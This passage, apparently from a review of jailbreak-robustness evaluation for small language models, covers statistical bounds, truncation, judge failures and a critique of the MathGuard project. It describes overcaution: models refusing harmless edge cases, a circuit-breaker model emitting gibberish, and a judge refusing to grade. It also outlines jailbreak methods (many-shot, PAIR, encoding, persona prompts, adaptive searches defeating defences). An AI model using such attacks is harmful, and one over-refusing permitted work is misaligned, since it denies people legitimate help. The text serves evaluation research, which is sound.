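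A model can also look less safe than it is if its reasoning is cut short. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a "refusal valley" in four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. A measure of their tendency to refuse started high, fell during the reasoning and recovered near the end. Output cut off partway through the reasoning could therefore contain harmful text even if the model would have refused once it finished.

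Scoring only the final answer avoids that problem, but if the model never finishes reasoning, there is no final answer to score. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses this rule with two measures: the share of responses containing refusal keywords and the share that Llama Guard labels safe. A blank answer contains no refusal keywords, so it would lower the first measure, but Llama Guard may well label it safe, which would raise the second.

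Kim and colleagues mention a possible remedy, inserting the closing marker after a fixed amount of reasoning to make the model answer. They expected this to improve safety but chose not to assume that a developer could do it. It would at least replace many unknown outcomes with answers that a judge could label.

Gibberish raises a similar problem even when the output is complete. Kim and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with circuit breakers had learned to write gibberish as an overcautious defence. HarmBench's rules count this as a blocked attack, which is fair when measuring harm, since the attacker can't use gibberish. But the model also responded with gibberish to XSTest's harmless prompts, where it counted as refusal.

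Keyword matching makes the opposite error, because it can count unusable answers as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each plain request, keyword matching labelled at least one answer to every request a "success", but the answers included incoherent and unrelated text. A separate label for unusable output, like the one in Bin Safi's study of rewritten Arabic and Hindi requests, avoids both errors.

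### Prompts that fill the context

A model's context, the limited number of tokens it can process at once, must hold both the prompt and the answer. If a prompt is too long, the software may drop part of it. Losing the beginning of a many-shot attack removes some of the examples meant to make the model comply, and losing the end may remove the request itself. If the prompt only just fits, the model has little room to answer. Each of these problems makes the attack look weaker. Truncation did affect a many-shot attack on the mathematics model that blocked everything.

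Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B with a context of 2,048 tokens, and one of their attacks put 20 pairs of harmful questions and answers before the request. If each pair took 100 tokens, only 48 tokens would remain for the request and the answer. According to the StrongREJECT-style judge, this attack succeeded on 44% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama 2. The attack was probably not lost entirely, since it often worked on Vicuna, but Llama 2's zero is weaker evidence of resistance than it would be with a longer context.

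A warning that the software shortened the input doesn't show whether anything important was lost. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested such a warning in a model that reads a document and makes a decision. The decisive evidence was missing in only a third of the flagged cases. That share depended on the test's design, but a warning about a shortened attack would be ambiguous in the same way. Someone has to check whether the request and the important parts of the attack are still there.

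### Judges that run out of tokens

A judge model that reasons before giving a verdict can run out of tokens before it gives one. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 50 adversarial and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a score, because they used all 16 on hidden reasoning. With 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini rated all 100 prompts and Gemini rated 99, and all three separated the two groups almost perfectly. The models were rating prompts, but a judge of answers could fail in the same way.

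The direction of the error depends on how the software records a blank answer. In an earlier round of tests, Leong's software recorded blanks as the highest risk, so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Software that recorded blanks as safe would have let every attack through.

Dropping the blanks isn't reliable either, because they may be more common for some kinds of answer than for others. With a limit of 80 tokens, o3 gave valid scores to only 13% of harmful prompts with GCG strings attached, while Leong's fitted curve implies it would score nearly all of the harmless ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the cause. But if harmful answers had the same effect on a judge, dropping the blanks would remove mostly harmful answers and make the tested model look safer.

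Raising the token limit doesn't always help. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten adversarial prompts. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search systems, one judge was still reasoning after 24,000 tokens, while a judge that didn't reason completed 2,354 calls with less than 1% truncated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes verdicts that were lost because they came at the end of explanations longer than 4,096 tokens. Its remedy is to require a fixed output format and stop a rerun if more than 1% of the verdicts are unreadable.

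A judge may also refuse to give a score. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which covers safety training for a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model, the judge, Claude, refused to grade two of the six safety questions, regardless of the model's answers. The published average was therefore based on only four questions, a fact missing from the original report.

### Bounds for the missing outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs 100 attacks, of which 70 finish and 7 of those succeed. The other 30 are cut off. Counting all 30 as safe gives an attack success rate of 7%, and leaving them out gives 7/70, or 10%. If all 30 would have turned harmful, the rate would be 37%. Without more information about the unfinished answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%:

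lowest rate = successes / all attacks

highest rate = (successes + unfinished) / all attacks

Running more attacks reduces the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts, but it doesn't narrow this range if the same share of answers is cut off. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, even if every answer is complete, 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%.

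Rerunning the unfinished attacks with a higher limit narrows the range. If 25 of the 30 then finish and 5 of those succeed, the true rate is between 12% and 17%. The researcher can also count an unfinished answer as a success if it already contains the harmful material, since nothing the model adds later would remove it.

Applying the formulas to Kim and colleagues' figures, with every unclosed output treated as unknown, gives these attack success rates:

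| Attack | Training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | TARS | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| PAIR | SFT | 25.6% | 30.8% |
| GCG | TARS | 4.9% | 36.3% |
| GCG | SFT | 15.9% | 24.0% |

The result under PAIR is much stronger evidence for TARS than the result under GCG. Under PAIR, TARS keeps its lead even in the worst case, because nearly all of its outputs reached an answer. Under GCG, the ranges overlap. The worst case is very unlikely, since some unclosed outputs were real refusals, but TARS's reported lead of about 8 points would disappear if roughly 29% of its unclosed outputs labelled safe, and none of SFT's, would have ended in harmful answers.

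### What a report should disclose

A safety report should state the length limits on the answer, the context and the judge, and the share of outputs that reached each limit. It should give these shares separately for each attack, and for the model before and after training, because training often changes answer length. It should also describe how unfinished reasoning, blank answers and gibberish were labelled, and give the lowest and highest possible rates if more than a few outcomes are missing.

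Some recent papers already do part of this. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical safety, gives its judge's 500-token limit and its rule for retrying failed calls, and states that all 12,000 responses received valid verdicts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) labels unreadable verdicts "ambiguous" instead of safe, and reports that none of its 9,060 stored verdicts were unreadable. Developers of small downloadable models should also rerun unfinished attacks with a much higher limit on answer length, since an attacker can set that limit too.

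## How many attacks, and how varied, does a claim of robustness need?

A test covers only the attacks in it, even if every answer is complete and every label is correct. It can use too few harmful requests, present them in too few styles, try each one too few times, or rely on prompts written to beat a different model. Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another, so ten thousand requests in the same role-play template still test only one template.

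### Too few requests

The number of requests a test needs depends on how rare the failures are. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to n requests is (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this chance for several benchmarks. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model that fails on 1% of requests would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time, but one that fails on 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a perfect score below 5%, a developer needs 299 requests for a failure rate of 1% and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

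Comparing two models can take more requests. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 160 per model. HarmBench's 400 requests are therefore enough to detect a large improvement, but not to rank two models that both rarely fail.

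A single harmful answer doesn't always count against a model. Suppose its failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. At 1%, 520 requests would produce about five harmful answers on average. Seeing just one therefore favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1.

### Why ten prompts from one template are not ten tests

These calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. But researchers often build attack sets by inserting many requests into a few templates. If a model has learned to distrust a template, it will tend to refuse most of the prompts that use it, so the tenth refusal adds little to the first nine. Kaur gives the standard correction:

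effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose 250 prompts use ten templates, with 25 prompts each. If ρ is only 0.1, the 250 prompts give as much information as about 74 independent prompts. If ρ is 1, they give as much as ten, because all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that such a group counts as one observation.

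Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, estimated the size of the problem by grouping prompts with similar text. They ran four sets of attacks on two models with 2.8 billion parameters and found that counting every prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. It could also change the score. On one set, a model's average score was 31% when every prompt had equal weight, 26% when every group did, and 20% when people had labelled the groups by hand. HarmBench's requests also form groups, though less distinctly.

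The correction can't compensate for attack styles that a test leaves out. A model that gives no harmful answers to 10,000 translated requests could still fail often under role-play. For instance, comparing the two CHASE defenders only under PAIR would have favored the PAIR-trained one, although it improved far less against the other attack families.

### One try or a hundred?

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later try. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, which gives the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success:

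1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance is about 60% for 90 tries and about 95% for 300.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated plain requests to Llama 2-7B at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Sampling 100 answers per request instead of one raised the success rate from zero to 100% with the keyword judge, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the stricter judge, Qwen3-30B. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

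The results from one try and from 100 are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.7% per try. Trying 50 such requests once each would produce no successes about 70% of the time. A judge's false positives could also produce the 50% rate, but the manual check suggests that most of the successes were real.

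Unequal numbers of tries can also make comparisons between attacks misleading. On Vicuna-7B, a rewriting attack that was allowed up to 25 answers per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, which was allowed one, succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. They also cut the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

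### Predicting what more tries would do

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the result from fewer tries. Using the average p in the formula can exaggerate the risk, because p varies between requests. Suppose that half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of tries. The average p is 1%, so the formula gives about 60% of requests succeeding at least once in 90 tries, but the actual share is about 42%.

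Estimating p separately for each request tends to err in the other direction. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 tries. A researcher would then estimate p as zero and predict that the request would never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that the requests' probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each request, then use the success rate after n tries to predict the rate after a larger number, N:

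predicted rate = 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose 100 tries succeed on 60% of requests and α is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, the share of requests without a success should fall from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the predicted success rate is about 84%.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two judges and two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points for estimating each request separately. In one of the tests on Llama, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization succeeded on 88.0% of requests after 1,000 tries. The new method had predicted 88.9%, while the separate estimates had predicted 65.4%.

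The method is less suited to models that appear very safe. Its predicted rate always approaches 100% as the tries increase, so it can't account for requests that a model would never answer. It also needs some successes, because if every try fails, the data can't determine α. In all of Feng and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 tries, so they don't show how well the method works when nearly every attack fails.

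Fewer tries are enough to learn how a model usually behaves. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times with the same wording. A judge labelled each answer a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label varied for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of this variation was noise in the software or the judge, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero, which should give nearly identical answers. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so the mix of topics also affects the result.

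For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends between one and ten answers per request in most cases, depending on the temperature settings. That is too few to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, at least one of ten independent tries would still succeed about 40% of the time.

### Small changes of wording

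An attacker can also reword a request between tries. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, then tested 25 variants of each. The models refused about 95% of the variants, but 28% of the GPT-4o prompts and 32% of the GPT-4.1 prompts had at least one variant that the model did not fully refuse.

These failures were concentrated in certain prompts. If every variant had been equally likely to get past GPT-4o, about 67% of its prompts would have had at least one failure. For example, variants of requests for ransomware notes got through fairly often, while those for malware code never did.

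The finding is less alarming than it may sound because Heverin counted partial help as a failure, and some variants asked only for a general description, which a model might reasonably give. The experiment also didn't repeat the original wording 25 times as a control, so chance may account for some of the failures. Neither model is small, and failure rates could be quite different for a model with a few billion parameters.

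Changing an attack's settings can have a similar effect. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with three sets of instructions for the attacker model and one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Qwen3-0.6B, the best of these nine combinations succeeded on 75% of requests, but 93% of requests succeeded with at least one of the nine.

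The difference was larger for an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 settings, its average success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was under 3%, and the best single setting reached 17%. But 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting. A paper could report any of these figures as the attack's success rate.

Maple and colleagues did not repeat the best setting 36 times for comparison, so part of the gain from trying 36 settings may come from the number of tries rather than the variety of settings. This distinction matters when comparing attacks, but less to a developer who wants to know how exposed a model is, since an attacker can vary the settings and keep trying.

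### Attacks aimed at another model

The CHASE defender is much less robust to attacks that adapt to it. Markasserithodi and colleagues gave it PAIR prompts prepared on other models, and none succeeded. But when they ran PAIR against the defender itself, it refused only 15% of the attacks based on BeaverTails requests and 11% of those based on JailbreakBench.

The 0% is an attack success rate from JailbreakBench's judge, while the 11% and 15% are refusal rates from the StrongREJECT test. A model can fail to refuse and still give an attacker nothing useful, so live PAIR did not necessarily succeed 85% to 89% of the time.

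But the choice of measure can't fully explain the contrast. On JailbreakBench, the defender's mean StrongREJECT score under live PAIR was 0.565. For the mean to be that high, at least 13% of the answers must have scored above 0.5, the cut-off Nguyen and colleagues used. Prepared prompts come from searching for weaknesses in a model other than the defender.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and used large computing budgets, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

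Three of the defences had trained models on existing attacks. An attacker model trained with GRPO beat one of them, circuit breakers, on every HarmBench request. Another had a reported prompt injection success rate of 2%, which an adaptive search raised to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training worked better there when it kept generating new attacks against the current model, but only for the kinds of attack it generated. This supports the idea behind self-play but doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack.

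None of the 12 defences used RL to teach refusal, so these results don't measure how well such training resists attack. Nasr and colleagues aimed to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A defence that makes attacks require a hundred times more effort could still be useful, especially when a company controls access to the model. It offers less protection for a small downloadable model, because an attacker can search privately for a working attack for as long as they like.

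An earlier study shows that even an adaptive attack can be too similar to the attacks a model was trained on to be a good test of robustness. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping with one kind of weapon. They used SFT to train three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3,725 known attacks covering many harmful topics. Afterwards, neither prepared attacks on the weapon topic nor PAIR, an adaptive attack run live, succeeded.

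But a hand-written prompt that approached the subject from an unusual angle succeeded in one, five and six of ten tries on the three versions. A random search for a string of tokens succeeded 97%, 51% and 0% of the time. Wang and colleagues think PAIR failed because its prompts resembled the attacks used in training. A test should therefore include adaptive attacks from several families, since an attack in a familiar style may fail even when it adapts to the model.

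### When a failed attack is good evidence

Attacks that succeed against nearly every model are not very useful for telling safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented success rates for a campaign, meaning one complete run of an adaptive attack. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure raises the odds that the tested model is acceptably safe ninefold (0.9/0.1). If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure raises those odds only 1.5-fold (0.15/0.1).

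The failure of a weak attack is also poor evidence of robustness, because the attack would probably have failed against an unsafe model too. To rule this out, researchers need a positive control, a model they know to be vulnerable. A copy of the tested model from before RL is a natural choice if it was clearly unsafe. If the attack works on that copy but fails on the trained model, the failure is less likely to be due to a badly configured attack.

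Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier replies. More independent evidence requires starting a new campaign, with a different random seed or a different person running the attack.

### What an adequate test set would contain

If developers claim that RL made a small model robust, a reasonable test would start with at least 300 distinct harmful requests, including some on topics the safety training didn't cover. A model that fails on 1% of requests would be unlikely to get a perfect score on that many. Testing a claim about rarer failures would take more requests.

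A test should present its requests in attack styles that work in different ways, such as token searches, persuasion, fiction, translation, encoding and long conversations. Some of these styles should be absent from the safety training. Each style needs its own result, because an average can hide a style that nearly always works. No formula gives the right number of styles, since there is no complete list to sample from. Developers can get a rough idea of the risk from unknown styles by leaving out one known style at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. The worst result is more informative than the average.

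Repeated sampling doesn't have to cover every request. When Feng and colleagues fitted their curve to 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. A developer could try all 300 requests once and a random 80 of them 100 times, which takes about 8,200 answers per style instead of 30,000. The developer should report success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries, along with the settings for each attack.

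Several of the attacks should adapt to the model. Researchers should run these from scratch on both the trained model and its pre-RL copy, with the same budget and several fresh starts. People who know how the defence works should attack it too. When Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on the same cases, the humans as a group succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. The test set also needs harmless requests in every attack style, to detect indiscriminate refusal.

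## What does a score of 0 successes in 96 attacks show?

MathGuard is an individual developer's attempt to teach a small mathematics model to refuse harmful calculations. After SFT and GRPO, the model blocked all 96 attacks in the developer's test. A blog post about the project, *i tried to teach a math ai to say no*, calls the model extremely robust and concludes that its safety generalises well beyond its training. The post describes the project's problems unusually openly, so readers can check that conclusion in some detail.

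### Training and results

The developer started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which answered every harmful request in HarmMathBench, a benchmark written for the project. The benchmark has 11 "seed" requests and 17 harder ones, on subjects such as poisoning, explosives and money laundering. The harder requests are disguised, for example as competition questions or business problems.

For SFT, the developer generated 936 examples: 500 ordinary problems with solutions, 300 harmful requests with two-sentence refusals, and 136 "edge cases" with helpful answers. Edge cases are legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a morphine dose. During GRPO, the model then earned 1 point for solving a problem correctly or refusing a harmful request, 0 for a wrong solution or for complying with a harmful request, and −2 for refusing anything harmless. In the last stage,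 based on Constitutional AI, a 3-billion-parameter critic revised the model's answers to fit ten written principles, and the model trained on the revisions.

| Stage | Seed requests refused (of 11) | Hard requests refused (of 17) | Edge cases wrongly refused (of 12) | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| SFT | 11 | 12 | 2 | 80% |
| GRPO | 11 | 14 | 4 | 80% |
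| Constitutional AI | 11 | 15 | 4 | 80% |

The post gives percentages, which convert to these counts. It doesn't state the number of edge cases, but two additional refusals raised the rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, which implies there were 12.

In the first GRPO run, the penalty for refusing harmless requests was only 0.5, and the model learned to refuse everything. The developer says a larger penalty fixed this. But in standard GRPO, if a group contains only refusals and answers that earn 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusals the same advantage whether the penalty is 0.5 or 2. The software also failed to read many of the model's solutions in early runs, so correct answers earned nothing. If later runs read them properly, that may have helped as much as the larger penalty.

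GRPO's measured benefit is small. After GRPO, the model refused two more hard requests than it did after SFT, but it also wrongly refused two more edge cases. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by d′, went from about 1.5 to 1.4, which is no real change with so few examples. The results look like a general increase in caution.

### The one apparent success

The 96 attacks came in six categories: personas, claims of professional authority, altered wording, fictional or educational framing, a series of harmless problems leading up to a harmful one, and many-shot prompts. A classifier flagged one answer, to a many-shot prompt, as harmful. The developer found that the model had only copied the harmless examples in the prompt and had run out of tokens before it reached the harmful question.

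The developer was right not to count this as a successful attack, but it wasn't a successful defence either, because the model never dealt with the harmful question. So at most 95 of the 96 trials tested the model's defences.

Truncation may have affected other trials too. The developer already knew it could distort results, because a limit of 256 tokens had cut the GSM8K score to 43%, and raising the limit to 512 brought the score back to 80%. The post doesn't give the limit for the attack test, but a model that worked through ten harmless problems in order could easily use 512 tokens before reaching the harmful one.

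The developer found the truncated answer only because the classifier flagged it, and the post mentions no check of the 95 answers labelled "blocked". If the classifier flags every answer that isn't a refusal, those 95 were probably all refusals, and the result is more reliable than it seems. If the classifier instead flags harmful content, some of the 95 could be unfinished or incoherent.

The classifier's accuracy is also unknown. A second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with it only 73% of the time when scoring the four versions of the model. The developer attributes the disagreement to the second judge, which treated "edge case" as meaning "borderline harmful". That seems plausible, but the post reports no human labels to check either judge against.

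### Easier requests, or suspicious wording?

After GRPO, the model still answered 3 of the 17 hard requests (18%) when none of the six kinds of attack was applied. Oddly, it answered none of the 96 requests that used an attack. If the two sets of prompts had been equally difficult, all three failures would have fallen among the 17 hard requests only about 0.3% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the attacks used requests that were easier to refuse. The model already refused all 11 seed requests, so if the attacks used similar calculations, it only had to keep refusing. The post doesn't say which calculations the attacks used.

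Another possibility is that the model refused because of how the attacks were presented. A prompt that tells a model it has no restrictions is a fairly obvious sign of an attack, and this model had become quicker to refuse. If that is the explanation, it would also refuse harmless calculations presented in the same way, which nobody tested.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a harmful request can be effective even without a jailbreak. The researchers gave Llama 2-7B 160 plain requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Repeating each of MathGuard's hard requests 50 times might therefore be a more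 severe test than the 96 attacks.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

The post credits the 96 blocks to "rl alignment", but doesn't report how the original model or the model after SFT alone did on these attacks. SFT had already taught the model to refuse all the seed requests and 12 of the hard ones, so SFT alone might have blocked all 96 attacks.

Even the original model might have failed to give harmful answers to some of the attacks. It readily answered plain harmful requests, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics could lose track of the question in a long story or a many-shot prompt.

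The test also came before the final stage of training. The finished model, which did best on the hard requests, has no reported result on the 96 attacks.

### Two upper bounds

Even if none of these problems existed and the model really did refuse all 96 times, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual formula for a margin of error can't measure this uncertainty, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula multiplies 1.96 by √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of attacks, so when p is 0, the margin of error is also 0.

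An exact bound comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. For n independent trials, setting the chance of no successes, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 96 trials, this is 3.1%. Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have seen no cases of a complication in n patients to assume a maximum risk of 3/n, if n is above 30. With 96 trials, 3/96 is also 3.1%.

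But the 96 prompts came from six categories. If prompts in the same category always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent trials, and the bound rises to 39%. The table shows some values in between, assuming 16 prompts in each category.

| Correlation within a category | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 38 | about 8% |
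| 0.5 | 11 | about 23% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The middle rows are approximate because they put an effective number of trials into the exact formula, whereas Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. The test can't show which row is right, since 96 identical outcomes give no information about how outcomes vary within a category.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether we count 96 independent trials or six. With 96, zero successes would be about 52 times as likely if the failure rate were 1% as if it were 5%. With six, the result would be only 1.3 times as likely.

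Truncation and judge errors would raise the bounds further. If the many-shot and gradual attacks ran out of tokens every time, the remaining 64 prompts in four categories would give bounds of 4.6% counting by prompt and 53% counting by category. If the classifier caught only half of harmful answers, the 3.1% bound would rise to about 6.1%.

Some of MathGuard's other results also rest on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a statistics package that reports no results for fewer than 15 items. The 17 hard requests are just above that minimum, and the 12 edge cases are below it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method for small samples. It gives a 95% interval for the refusal rate after GRPO of 59% to 94% on hard requests and 14% to 61% on edge cases.

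Neither upper bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for a different set, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. For example, MathGuard's failure rate on its own hard requests was 18%, far above the 3.1% bound.

### Harm that the question doesn't mention

Two of the hard requests succeeded as attacks at every stage of training. Both look like ordinary word problems but are dangerous because of what their answers mean. One describes a dosing schedule and asks how long it takes to reach a toxic level. The other asks for a dose as a percentage of a lethal one.

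It isn't obvious that a model should refuse these two questions. A pharmacist or a worried parent might ask either one, and one of the developer's own principles is that words such as "lethal" also appear in legitimate contexts. Chouldechova and colleagues raised similar doubts about a published set of "harmful" requests. Of ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be allowed in two. If MathGuard's two questions deserve answers, the final model handled all 17 hard requests correctly.

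If they are harmful, they are part of a wider problem that Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call consequence-blindness, in which models judge a request by how it sounds and pay too little attention to what the answer would make possible. The researchers wrote 600 requests in which the wording and the likely outcome could each be safe or risky. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences and compared it with versions trained on other kinds of safe answers.

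| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests in innocent wording answered | Harmless requests in alarming wording refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Safe answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

All three kinds of training made the model answer far fewer of the harmful requests and refuse at least twice as many of the harmless ones. Training it to reason about consequences gave the best balance, raising d′ from 0.4 to about 0.9, but the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests poorly. The results also depend on GPT-4o, which both generated the requests and scored the answers.

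The MathGuard developer suspects that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't reason well enough to recognise implied harm, however it is trained. That may be true, but failing to refuse doesn't prove it. Wu and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B distinguished dangerous outcomes from safe ones almost perfectly, even when the wording was misleading, but the model often didn't act on that information. A model a fifth of that size might not have the information. A multiple-choice test like Bin Safi's, on what the answer to a prompt would tell someone, could help settle whether it does.

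### What survives of the claim

MathGuard shows that a few hundred examples can teach a very small model to refuse harmful calculations that it used to perform. The attack result also rules out extreme weakness, if the classifier's labels are right. If half of all attack styles like these worked reliably, the chance that all six tested styles would fail would be less than 2%. Pal's tests with jailbreak templates showed that some small models are that weak.

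The claim that the safety generalises well beyond training has much less support. None of the attacks was adaptive. The post also doesn't say whether the 300 harmful training examples included fictional framing or any of the other attack styles, so readers can't tell which attacks were new to the model.

A better test could have put each of the 17 hard requests into all six attack styles, which would take 102 prompts, six more than the developer used. Comparing the results with those for the plain requests would show the effect of the attacks, and running the same prompts on the original model and the SFT model would show the effect of GRPO. Putting the 12 edge cases into the same six styles would take another 72 prompts and show whether the model was refusing only because of the style.

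Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for any new defence. That would have covered every answer in the original test. The larger version, with 174 prompts and three models, would produce 522 answers, which one person could still read.
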